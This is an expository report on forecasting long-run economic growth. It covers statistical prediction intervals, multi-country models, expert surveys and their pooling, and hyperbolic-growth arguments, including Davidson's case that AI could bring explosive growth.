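A parameter $d$ measures how persistent shocks are. At $d=0$, a shock changes the level of income for good but soon stops affecting growth. At $d=1$, it changes the growth rate for good. At negative values, income tends to move back towards its old path. Because the model allows all these cases, the method doesn't require taking a side in the dispute over permanent shocks. Müller and Watson first treat all values from −0.4 to 1 as equally likely, then use the data to reweight them. For American GDP per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well, but the data are only about a twentieth as probable at 0.6 as at 0. The final interval averages over the values that remain plausible.

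Because so few numbers can't settle the value of $d$, they also calculate a more cautious interval, widened until it has the stated coverage under many different patterns of persistence. Their intervals for average growth over 75 years are:

| Data | 67% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–2014 | 1.5–2.4% | 0.9–2.7% |
| 1947–2014, cautious version | 0.5–2.4% | −0.9–3.2% |
| 1901–2014 | 1.4–2.7% | 0.7–3.3% |

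At the bottom of the cautious 90 percent interval, income halves in 75 years. The cautious version reaches so low because it allows that the slow growth at the end of the sample might persist. The two versions are the same for the data since 1901. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2020), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, applied other methods to the same kind of data and got wider intervals, especially for GDP.

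The intervals for average growth get narrower as the horizon lengthens, but uncertainty about the level of income increases. With the data since 1901, the 67 percent interval for average growth is 0.2–4.5 percent over ten years and 1.4–2.7 percent over 75 years. Income at the top of the interval is about one and a half times income at the bottom after ten years, and more than two and a half times after 75 years.

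On post-war data, the 90 percent interval for average annual growth over 75 years is wider for output per hour (0.0–3.2 percent) than for GDP per person (0.9–2.7 percent). The interval for GDP per person is probably too narrow, because it partly reflects a rise in employment that happened to offset the productivity slowdown after 1973.

### How often such intervals have been right

A forecaster who applied the simple independent-growth formula in 1946 to data since 1901 would have given a 67 percent interval of 0.1 to 3.7 percent for average growth over the next 46 years. Growth actually averaged 2.1 percent. With the lower post-war volatility, which nobody could have known in advance, the interval would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. Müller and Watson regard the wide interval as more sensible in 1946 than it looks now, because many people then feared a return to the 1930s. Conversely, an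 interval estimated from calm decades will be too narrow if volatility rises.

Lunsford and West ran a broader test on 17 countries with data from 1871 to 2017. Starting with 48 years of data and moving forward a year at a time, they forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years and counted how often the outcome fell inside a 68 percent interval. They avoided 90 percent intervals because too few outcomes fall in the tails to test them.

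With Müller and Watson's method, the median share of outcomes inside the interval was 64 percent, close to the 68 percent target. But the share was within ten points of the target in fewer than half of the cases, and below 38 percent in about a sixth of them. Fifty-year intervals performed worst. For the United States, 70 to 77 percent of outcomes fell inside, depending on the horizon, so the intervals were slightly too wide. The U.S. result is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because the data contain only one or two separate fifty-year outcomes per country, and the United States had one of the steadiest growth records.

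### 113 countries around a common trend

Studying many countries together gives more information about long-run growth. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) did this in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, using GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, although only 36 to 52 of them have data in any given year before 1950. They wanted forecasts for estimating the cost of climate change, because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide depends partly on how rich people will be when it occurs. The Review of Economics and Statistics published the final version as *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022).

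The model first splits the logarithm of each country's income into a part common to all countries and a gap:

$$y_{i,t} = f_t + c_{i,t}$$

The common part $f_t$ stands for growth at the frontier. Müller and colleagues tie it to average income in the OECD countries, weighted by population, so the frontier here is the rich world as a whole and not just the United States. It grows according to

$$f_t - f_{t-1} = m_t + a_t, \qquad m_t = \mu + \rho\,(m_{t-1}-\mu) + e_t$$

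where $a_t$ is a short-lived shock and $m_t$ is the underlying growth rate. Growth can stay above or below its long-run average $\mu$ for generations, but it eventually returns. They assume that half of any departure disappears in 50 to 150 years. They also assume that the underlying rate typically strays from its average by between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, with values near 1 most likely.

The gap $c_{i,t}$ also shrinks over time, at a different speed in each country. Suppose a country has a quarter of the income it is heading for, relative to the frontier. If half of the gap (in logarithms) closes in 100 years, the country will reach half of that income after a century, which adds about 0.7 points a year to its growth. If closing half the gap takes 400 years, it adds only about 0.2 points. The estimated half-lives are mostly very long, with a median of 233 years for all countries, 70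 for Liberia and 413 for the United States. Countries tend towards a level only a little over half of the OECD average, so very rich countries are heading slowly down towards it. Singapore's median forecast is growth of only 1.4 percent a year over the next century.

Finally, countries can belong to groups whose gaps move together, and the groups can themselves be linked. Müller and colleagues estimated the groups rather than choosing them in advance. One group included the former Soviet bloc, another included English-speaking countries, and a third included ten European countries. Panama was grouped with fast-growing Asian economies, and 24 countries had no close links to any others.

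The model has more than 800 parameters. To estimate them, Müller and colleagues kept only movements in the data that last longer than about 15 years, as in the earlier method, and started from assumptions about the plausible range of each parameter.

### Intervals for the United States and the world

The median forecast for the next hundred years is growth of 1.7 percent a year in the OECD countries, 2.1 percent elsewhere and 2.0 percent for the world. The table gives the 67 percent intervals.

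| | Next 50 years | Next 100 years | Income after 100 years, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.6–2.7% | 0.7–2.6% | 2.0–13 |
| OECD countries | 0.7–2.6% | 0.8–2.6% | 2.2–13 |
| Other countries | 1.1–3.1% | 1.1–3.0% | 3.0–20 |
| World | 1.0–3.0% | 1.1–3.0% | 2.9–18 |

Under the model, the outcome has a one-in-three chance of falling outside these intervals. If the distribution were normal, the 90 percent interval for the United States over a century would run from about 0 to 3.3 percent a year, or from no growth to a 25-fold rise in income. That is nearly twice as wide as the interval from the simplest calculation, 1.15 to 2.85 percent. Experts later trimmed the tails of the model's distribution.

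Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the underlying growth rate. If a departure from the average takes about a century to fade by half, 118 years of data cover little more than one swing, which is too little to estimate the long-run average well. The 67 percent interval for $\mu$ alone is 0.8 to 2.8 percent.

The width of the forecast interval also depends on judgement. The data contain almost no information about how far the underlying rate typically strays, so the estimate stays close to the starting assumption. When Müller and colleagues halved the assumed size of these movements, the 67 percent interval for frontier growth over a century narrowed from 0.9–2.7 to 1.3–2.6 percent; raising the assumed size by half widened the interval to 0.5–2.9 percent. They acknowledge that other economists might reasonably start from a different assumption.

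### How pooling countries narrows the intervals

To see what the other countries contribute, Müller and colleagues reran the model for each country using only that country's data. The 67 percent intervals over fifty years were much wider for most countries, and for many poor countries they included half a century of stagnation or decline. Some forecasts were absurd. The median forecast put South Korea's income per person in a hundred years at more than six times America's, because South Korea's own data don't show what happens when a country catches up. Forecasts for Denmark and Ecuador hardly changed.

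Pooling narrows the forecast ranges partly because the model can use data from other countries to estimate persistence for those with short or turbulent records, and partly because it assumes that every country's expected income eventually converges on the same path. The data support that assumption only weakly. The spread of incomes between countries grew from the early 1950s to the 1990s and has been roughly stable since. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the assumption rather than from additional evidence.

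The 113-country model also gives a wider interval for American growth than Müller and Watson's earlier estimate. Using American data since 1901, they put a 67 percent probability on growth averaging 1.2 to 2.9 percent a year over fifty years. The 113-country model gives 0.6 to 2.7 percent, because it allows for larger and longer swings in underlying growth.

Müller and colleagues also re-estimated the model with data ending in 1977, 1987 and 1997 and compared its forecasts with what followed. The forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic about how countries would do relative to the frontier, and about half of the outcomes fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted range. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were much better. Frontier growth was below the median forecast in all six comparisons, though never far below. These comparisons overlap heavily, and the longest covers 40 years, so the hundred-year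 intervals remain untested.

### A change of regime

The model can produce long booms and long slumps, but only of roughly the kind seen since 1900. Even if typical movements in underlying growth were 2 percentage points, the largest value Müller and colleagues allow, a growth rate of 30 percent would be about 14 standard deviations above average. The model therefore gives explosive growth a probability of practically zero. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence about whether some new technology could cause such growth. Müller and Watson acknowledge that a large enough break after the sample ends can make any method of this kind fail. They also point out that their normal approximation could fail if a rare catastrophe greatly changed average growth over the whole forecast period.

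Because the data start in 1900, they include only the last of the three breaks in growth that Philippon dates to about 1650, 1830 and 1930. A century without a larger break is also weak evidence that the next century won't have one. If such a break had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it would be absent from a 118-year record about 30 percent of the time, yet it would have a 63 percent chance of happening in the next hundred years. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the probability of a break, which may be low, from evidence outside the model.

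### Structural projections to 2050 and beyond

Most organisations that publish long-range projections use models of investment, labour and technology instead. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) lists 22 recent projections. Thirteen use growth models descended from Solow's, and only two, Lunsford and West's and the 113-country model, are purely statistical. The projections generally show growth in world income per person continuing to slow because of ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. The 113-country model's median of 2.0 percent for the world implies little or no slowdown.

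For countries at the technological frontier, the structural projections depend mostly on an assumed rate of technological progress. Liu and McKibbin assume that American labour productivity will grow by 1.4 percent a year, a rate they take from the Congressional Budget Office. The Australian Treasury assumed 1.7 percent in 2013, and in an OECD model from 2023 labour efficiency grows by 1 percent a year in the long run. Other studies assume that total factor productivity will grow by 0.7 to 1.5 percent a year. For the United States, such projections are therefore close to trend extrapolations with a rate below 2 percent. They add more to a simple extrapolation for countries that are catching up, but they also disagree most about those countries.

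Agreement among the projections is partly due to a few shared sources. Two of the multi-sector models on the list adopt the OECD's path for GDP, and three official agencies draw on or align with the forecasts of one consultancy, Oxford Economics.

Central forecasts for the United States differ by much less than the uncertainty around them. For 2021–45, the Social Security Trustees projected growth in GDP per person of 1.6 percent a year, and Lunsford and West's better-performing models, using data since 1973, gave 1.5 to 1.7 percent. Over 25 years, growth of 1.4 percent a year leaves income 14 percent lower than growth of 2 percent. Lunsford and West's 68 percent interval, calculated with Müller and Watson's method, is 0.7 to 2.3 percent, and income after 25 years would be about a third lower at the bottom of that range than at the top.

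Liu and McKibbin prefer scenarios to intervals for such long horizons because they think intervals become too wide to be informative. Scenarios show what follows from a given assumption about ageing or technology, but a pension planner can't use them without probabilities to decide how much weight to give to growth of 1 percent. The baselines also leave out major technological breakthroughs, which Liu and McKibbin think will probably occur but are too uncertain in nature to include.

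## Expert panels on growth to 2100 and beyond

Researchers have asked panels of economists how fast they expect income to grow over the next century and how uncertain they are. Economists can consider technologies and disasters that a model fitted to data since 1900 cannot account for because those data contain no precedent. Climate economists, who need such forecasts to project emissions and damage, ran the two main surveys.

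### The 2018 survey of world growth

In the summer of 2014, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus began sending a questionnaire to 25 economists. They approached some of the best-known researchers on growth and asked them to suggest others, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, by Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues. The experts came from around the world, but many were American. ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects* puts the final panel at sixteen. Gillingham and colleagues count thirteen complete sets of answers for the period to 2100.

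Each expert gave five percentiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th) for average growth in GDP per person over 2010–2050 and 2010–2100. An expert whose 10th percentile is 1 percent thinks growth has a one-in-ten chance of averaging less than that. The questions covered the world, the United States, China, and high-, middle- and low-income countries. The researchers averaged each percentile across the panel and fitted a normal distribution to the averages.

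Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, report median growth of 2.1 percent a year for the world from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They also made a purely statistical forecast using Müller and Watson's method. The table shows the income implied by each set of growth rates.

| Forecast | Growth a year, 2010–2100 | Income in 2100, as a multiple of 2010 |
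|---|---|---|
| Experts, median | 2.1% | 6.5 |
| Experts, middle range | 1.4–2.9% | 3.5–13 |
| Statistical method, middle range | 1.7–2.7% | 4.6–11 |
| Experts, 90% interval | 0.3–3.9% | 1.3–32 |

The experts' middle range, which holds about half of the probability, is 50 percent wider than the statistical one. The survey did not cover percentiles below the 10th or above the 90th, so the 90 percent interval comes from the fitted normal curve. Growth above the median rate adds more to income than growth equally far below it takes away, so expected income in 2100 is roughly ten times the 2010 level, well above the median of 6.5 times.

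The median is close to the American trend, but it is a forecast of world growth, which includes catch-up by poorer countries. A panel could therefore expect 2.1 percent for the world and much less for frontier economies.

### Disagreement that the pooling left out

The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) gives a probability curve fitted to the answers of each of the eleven experts who had replied by July 2015. Eight of them expected world growth to average between 2.0 and 2.7 percent. The other three expected 0.6, 1.5 and 4.3 percent. The experts differed even more in confidence. The most confident expert's curve had a standard deviation of 0.17 points, so that expert was about 95 percent sure that growth over ninety years would average between 2.0 and 2.7 percent. The least confident expert's curve had a standard deviation of 2.16 points.

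When researchers average percentiles, the pooled standard deviation is close to the average of the individual ones, here 1.15 points. That leaves out the experts' disagreement about the central forecast. The alternative is to average their probabilities, as if each expert were equally likely to be right. The variance of the pooled forecast is then

$$\sigma^2 = \overline{\sigma_i^2} + \operatorname{var}(\mu_i)$$

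where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of expert $i$'s curve. For the eleven experts, this gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 points instead of 1.15. The probability that growth averages more than 5 percent rises from about 1 percent to about 5 percent, and more than half of that comes from the one expert who expected 4.3 percent.

The two pooling methods in the 2015 results give nearly the same answer, but both leave out the disagreement among the experts. This would be reasonable if the experts had the same evidence and differed only through random misjudgement, which averaging cancels. But economists who disagree about whether the great inventions are over have better reasons for differing, so the published standard deviation is probably too small to summarize what the panel believed.

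The average forecast also depends on who replied. Without the most optimistic of the eleven respondents, the average would have been 2.1 percent instead of 2.3, and without the most pessimistic, 2.5. The pooled mean was 2.29 percent in 2015, while *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2016) gives 2.06 percent. The lower figure makes income in 2100 about 18 percent smaller.

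### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes a second survey, which the research institute Resources for the Future ran to help estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. The survey reached to 2300 because some of that damage will occur centuries from now. It covered average income in the OECD countries, where growth is closer to growth at the frontier than it is in the world as a whole.

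Ten economists recommended by their peers gave video interviews of about two hours each in 2019 and 2020. They included Charles Jones, Robert Gordon, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu. Each estimated the 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of income per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, so this survey did cover the tails.

The team combined the answers by averaging probabilities, once with equal weights and once with weights based on a test devised by Roger Cooke, one of Rennert's co-authors. Before forecasting, the experts answered eleven questions to which the interviewers already knew the answers. They included one on how fast China had grown between 1980 and 2017, one on the average error of the Congressional Budget Office's five-year forecasts, and others on the cost of starting a business in rich and poor countries. For each, the experts gave a median and a 90 percent range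 without looking anything up.

If an expert judges uncertainty well, 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the range, 45 percent between its bottom and the median, 45 percent between the median and its top, and 5 percent above it. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the actual shares over $N$ questions $s_i$. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

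$$\text{accuracy} = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. An expert scores 0.71 if one of the eleven true answers falls outside the expert's range and five fall inside it on each side of the median. That was the highest score on the panel, and the lowest was 0.0003.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies accuracy by a measure of how narrow the ranges are. Experts whose accuracy score is below 0.05 get no weight. In the long run, experts earn the highest expected weight by stating the percentiles they believe. One of the ten economists declined to take the test, and six of the other nine received weights between 3 and 30 percent. Rennert and colleagues could have chosen the accuracy cut-off that maximised the combined score, but that would have given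 one person all the weight.

Earlier panels provide good evidence for the method, because weights calculated from some of the known questions did better on the remaining ones than equal weights did. The growth panel also did well compared with earlier studies, in which about three quarters of 530 experts fell below the 0.05 threshold.

Eleven questions are too few to separate skill from luck. When the team randomly shuffled the answers among the experts a thousand times, accuracy scores differed about as much in the shuffled panels as in the real one. Only the differences in the width of the experts' ranges were clearly greater than chance would produce. Knowing how fast China grew is also a different skill from judging growth in the twenty-second century. The choice of weights mattered fairly little here. Performance weighting gave the lower median, but the two medians were nearly equal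 by 2300.

### Combining the experts with the statistical model

The experts forecast only one average for four dates, but estimates of climate damage need a figure for every country in every year. The team therefore took 2,000 simulated futures from the 113-country model of Müller, Stock and Watson and adjusted the probability of each one to fit the experts' forecasts. For example, if 5 percent of the model's futures exceed some income in 2200 but the experts gave that outcome only a 1 percent chance, each of those futures gets about a fifth of its original probability.

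The experts' influence grows with the horizon, from zero in 2030 to about 12 percent in 2050 and 41 percent in 2100, and from 2200 onwards their distribution replaces the model's. Both versions of the experts' distribution have lower medians and narrower ranges than the model's, so the adjustment lowers and narrows the long-run forecast. In the 2018 study, by contrast, the experts gave a wider range than the statistical method, so whether economists seem more or less certain than a model depends on which model is used.

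The team also limited the model's extreme values. A few simulated futures had growth above 5 percent a year until 2300, which would put average income above $10 billion per person. For each horizon up to 150 years, the team found the fastest and slowest growth that any country had recorded over that length of time, such as 7.0 percent a year in Equatorial Guinea from 1958 to 2008. They took long-run limits of −0.88 and 5.1 percent a year from the survey. They then applied the looser of the two limits at each end and set any value beyond it to the limit, which affected less than 1 percent of the values in each tail.

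These limits remove absurd results that come from the model's mathematics rather than its data. Reweighting can make a simulated future more or less likely but cannot add one that the model never produced. An expert who expected a complete change in how economies grow could hardly affect the result.

### Opposite conclusions about emissions

The publicity for the 2018 study emphasised fast growth. According to *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), carbon concentrations had a more than 35 percent chance of exceeding even the most severe available climate scenario. Rennert and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Emissions in their most severe comparison scenario stay above the 99th percentile of their projections until the middle of the next century.

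The main reason is climate policy. Christensen and colleagues assumed little would be done to limit emissions, so faster growth meant more carbon. Rennert and colleagues surveyed a separate panel on emissions, which allowed for future policies and cleaner technology. Several of its members thought rapid growth would eventually speed up the move away from fossil fuels. The 35 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to actual emissions, but this is not evidence against the survey's range for growth. Rennert and colleagues found that the standard climate scenarios mainly leave out slow growth, whereas Gillingham had warned about fast growth.

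### Reasons for slow and fast growth

Experts on the Resources for the Future panel most often named climate change as a possible cause of very slow growth, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises. This creates a risk of double counting, because the team planned to subtract further climate damage later and wanted forecasts that excluded it. Only two of the ten experts gave adjusted figures, and several others said they could not separate climate from everything else in their forecasts.

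One expert's percentiles allowed for events that would end global civilisation. The team excluded those answers because they distorted the combined distribution and did not suit federal policy analysis. That may be sensible for setting a carbon price, but the lower tail now covers only futures in which civilisation survives, and a complete forecast of income in 2300 would have to include the risk that it does not.

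Experts most often cited rapid technological progress as the reason for very fast growth, ahead of regional cooperation and advances in medicine. Neither study reports a separate probability for growth driven by AI. The first panel answered starting in 2014 and the second in 2019 and 2020, both before the recent advances in AI.

The panels considered fast growth unlikely. The curve fitted to the 2018 panel's forecasts gives a 4 percent chance that world growth averages more than 4 percent a year until 2100. The second panel gave a 1 percent chance that OECD growth averages more than 4.4 percent a year until 2300.

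Neither number is the probability of explosive growth, which might be too brief to show clearly in a long average. If income per person grew by 30 percent a year for one decade and by 2 percent in the other eighty years, growth over 2010–2100 would average 4.8 percent. The 2018 curve gives less than a 1 percent chance of an average that high, but this depends on the shape of a normal curve far beyond the highest percentile the experts supplied. Pooling the forecasts by probabilities would make that chance several times higher. Over the 280 years to 2300, the same explosive decade would raise average growth only to 2.9 percent, which is well inside the second panel's range.

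The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a later panel that considered AI directly. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies would be at least 10 percent in 2050.

### Anchoring on the historical average

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, a bias psychologists call anchoring. The 2014 questionnaire included a chart of world growth from 1900 to 2000. The growth rates listed in the 2015 results for the four quarters of that century average about 2.2 percent, almost the same as the panel's central forecast. The Resources for the Future interviewers also supplied historical data.

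*Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth* (Christensen 2013) describes an earlier, unpublished survey of seven economists that Nordhaus carried out in 1995. Their median forecasts for periods running to 2200 averaged the same 2.2 percent.

The agreement could come from anchoring, or from a sound judgement that the long-run average is the best starting point. Comparing the answers with those of similar experts who had seen no chart would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a panel's median near 2 percent adds little evidence for the trend, because the experts already knew about it. Their departures from the trend are more informative. Most members of the second panel expected growth below the average of the past hundred years, even though they had seen that history.

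### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Forecasters can at least test a statistical method on past data, as Lunsford and West did. Asking today's economists what they would have predicted in 1920 wouldn't test their forecasting, because they already know what happened.

Professional ten-year forecasts can be checked against actual growth, and those Kose examined were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points a year. Century forecasts may not share that bias, since they depend less on the current boom or slump. But if the 2018 median growth forecast were too high by only a quarter as much, or 0.3 percentage points a year, the income it implies for 2100 would be about 30 percent too high.

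Even in 2100, the growth record will reveal little about how well the experts judged their own uncertainty. It takes about fifteen independent outcomes to distinguish experts whose 80 percent ranges contain the outcome 80 percent of the time from experts whose ranges contain it half the time. The panel will have only one outcome for the world, and the regional outcomes won't be independent because the same wars and inventions will affect them. A single outcome can refute only the most confident forecasts. For example, growth of 1.5 percent would be almost five standard deviations below the central forecast of the most confident expert in the 2015 results, but it would be unsurprising under most of the other experts' forecasts.

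The middle of these distributions is therefore more useful than the tails. A planner can reasonably conclude from the panels that well-informed economists thought annual growth of 1 percent and 3 percent were both quite possible. An estimate that an outcome has a 1 percent chance depends on a few people's answers, the rule used to pool them and often a fitted curve, and nobody has shown that experts can judge such small probabilities over a century.

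The first period in Nordhaus's 1995 survey was 1990–2025, so anyone who still has the seven economists' answers could score their forecasts for that period now. The 2018 panel's forecasts for 2010–2050 can't be scored for another quarter of a century.

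## Whether 150 years or 10,000 years of growth is the better guide

The 2014 questionnaire showed economists a chart of growth since 1900. A chart of the last 10,000 years would instead have shown the growth of world output rising from near zero to about 3 percent a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) notes that growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent within a few decades.

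The 150-year record of 2 percent growth covers income per person at the frontier, while the 10,000-year record covers world output, which also grows when population grows and when poor countries catch up. But the two records still conflict, because growth in income per person also sped up over the centuries before 1870. Davidson gives more weight to the recent record for near-term forecasts, because its data are better, and more weight to the long record for distant dates.

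### More people, more ideas

The standard explanation for the acceleration comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In his simplest model, output depends on technology $A$ and on the number of people $p$ working a fixed amount of land:

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 1$$

Income per person is $A\,p^{\alpha-1}$, which falls as more people share the land. Kremer assumes, as Malthus did, that population grows whenever income is above a certain level and shrinks whenever it is below. Better technology therefore leads to more people rather than richer people. He also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the invention, so technology grows in proportion to population, at rate $gp$. Together these assumptions give

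$$\frac{\dot p}{p} = k\,p, \qquad k = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(t) = \frac{1}{1/p_0 - kt}$$

When population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 32 years, the next takes 16 and the one after that 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years. Unlike exponential growth, this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, reaches infinity in a finite time, $1/(kp_0)$ years after the start.

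In Kremer's data, which begin a million years ago, the annual population growth rate rises by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. Had that pattern continued from 1960, when 3 billion people were alive, population would have become infinite in 2023. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell, and world population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

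Kremer did not expect growth to become infinite. In the fuller version of his model, population adjusts slowly, so income gradually rises, and once people are rich enough, they have fewer children. Galor and Weil (1998), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, describe a similar sequence, from Malthusian stagnation to a fall in birth rates.

Kremer also tested the model on regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and so presumably the most people at the start, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four surviving regions ending up in this order would be one in 24. But Davidson points out that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate.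 The model fits the regions' population densities less well than their technological ranking. To match the Old World's density, Kremer needs a $k$ about six times the one he estimated from world population, and even then the model predicts only a sixth of the actual density in the Americas.

### Growth modes and fitted curves

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he finds that world output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. In his preferred version of the model, industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but it takes over from farming so gradually that its contribution doesn't exceed farming's until 2020. The model implies world growth of about 5.7 percent a year at that point and eventually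 more than 11 percent, whereas actual growth has been nearer 3 percent.

To date the next jump, Hanson assumes that the industrial mode will last for about as many doublings of output as earlier modes did. The preferred version gives 1976, 1996, 2067 or 2075, depending on how he counts doublings. The first two dates had already passed when he did the calculation. After the jump, output would double about every two weeks. A simpler version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. In a message announcing the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he said that a faster mode might arrive within 50 years, or by 2048.

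Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simpler version forecast a 35-fold rise in world output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise, while the version he preferred forecast only a 22-fold rise. The simpler version's success is encouraging, but Hanson chose the number of modes after seeing the whole record, and the predicted date of the next jump is based on two or three earlier ones.

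Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a smooth acceleration and allowed for random shocks. Roughly, his model is

$$\text{growth rate of } y = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \text{shock}$$

where $y$ is world output, $s$ reflects investment and $\delta$ is usually a small rate of depreciation. If $B$ is zero, growth is steady apart from the shocks. If $B$ is above zero, growth rises with the size of the economy, and output can become infinite in finite time. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by almost half. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and Davidson reports that the model gives even odds of a year with 30 percent growth by 2043.

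Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. He thinks the economy could collapse as well as take off. When he adds natural resources that economic activity uses up, output in a simulated economy begins to grow explosively and then falls to zero.

The projected dates depend heavily on the data, and several have passed:

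| Curve | Data end in | Infinity reached in |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's, population | about 1960 | 2026 |
| Hanson's hyperbola, for comparison with his modes | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, with an older output series | 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman, preferred series | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, preferred series | 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, data back to 1 million BC, yearly since 1950 | 2019 | 2060 |

With data up to 2000, Roodman's preferred method predicted that world output would become infinite in 31 years, and with data up to 2019 it still predicted a wait of 28 years, until 2047. On a smooth path to infinity in year $T$, growth in year $t$ is about $1/(B(T-t))$, so reaching infinity in 2047 requires growth of 6.5 percent in 2019 and 8.7 percent in 2026. The world economy has been growing at less than half that pace. Random shocks could explain one slow decade, but Roodman finds that output has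 moved steadily lower within the model's predicted range since 1960.

The model also fails on income per person. When Roodman fitted it to income per person in France, his stand-in for the frontier, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC.

### How much the ancient figures can show

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so most of the early output data are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. Brad DeLong estimated early incomes from population figures, using the relation between population growth and income in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Roodman distrusts that method. He assumes an income of $400 a person in 10,000 BC and has income rise and fall with population between the dates for which he has estimates. In his series, income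 therefore falls after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe because fewer workers shared the land.

The population estimates are weak too. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's figures for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concludes that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise was part of a much older acceleration. A single transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

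We can conclude little from these data, because changing one estimate reverses the trend. In Kremer's table, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth speeds up from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 percent afterwards. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50 percent higher, growth instead slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. Roodman gives a margin of error of 75 percent for that date.

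Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted this point in the comments on Garfinkel's essay but still thought smooth acceleration more likely, because growth kept rising after 1500, a period with better data. Garfinkel answered that one transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether $B$ equals 1, as in Kremer's model, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. That is correct, but Garfinkel's estimate of the equivalent exponent for population up to 1700 ranges from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the early data don't show that it is above zero either.

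Roodman's results slightly favour jumps. His model, fitted to data up to 1700, gives only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as it was in 1820. If growth has come in jumps, there is no basis for a date such as 2047, but another acceleration is still possible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that a history of jumps raises the question of whether a still faster mode could follow.

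### Falling birth rates and the end of acceleration

Davidson tries to explain both records with one theory. If a country doubles its workers and its machines, it can build a second copy of every factory and double its output. If its technology improves as well, output more than doubles. For most of history, more output led to more machines and more people, and more people came up with more ideas, all of which could raise output further.

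Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. More output then raised income per person instead of population, which broke the feedback. Machines and ideas still increased with output, but Davidson estimates that the gains from these alone were too small to keep growth accelerating, because each advance in technology takes more research than the last. Growth at the frontier became steady, and without advanced AI he expects it to slow as population growth falls.

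AI could restore the feedback if output could buy machines that do whatever workers do. A growing economy could then expand its workforce by building more of these machines, and the larger workforce would produce more ideas and more output. Davidson thinks there is a better than 30 percent chance that AI this capable will arrive early enough to matter this century, and a better than one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying these gives his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100.

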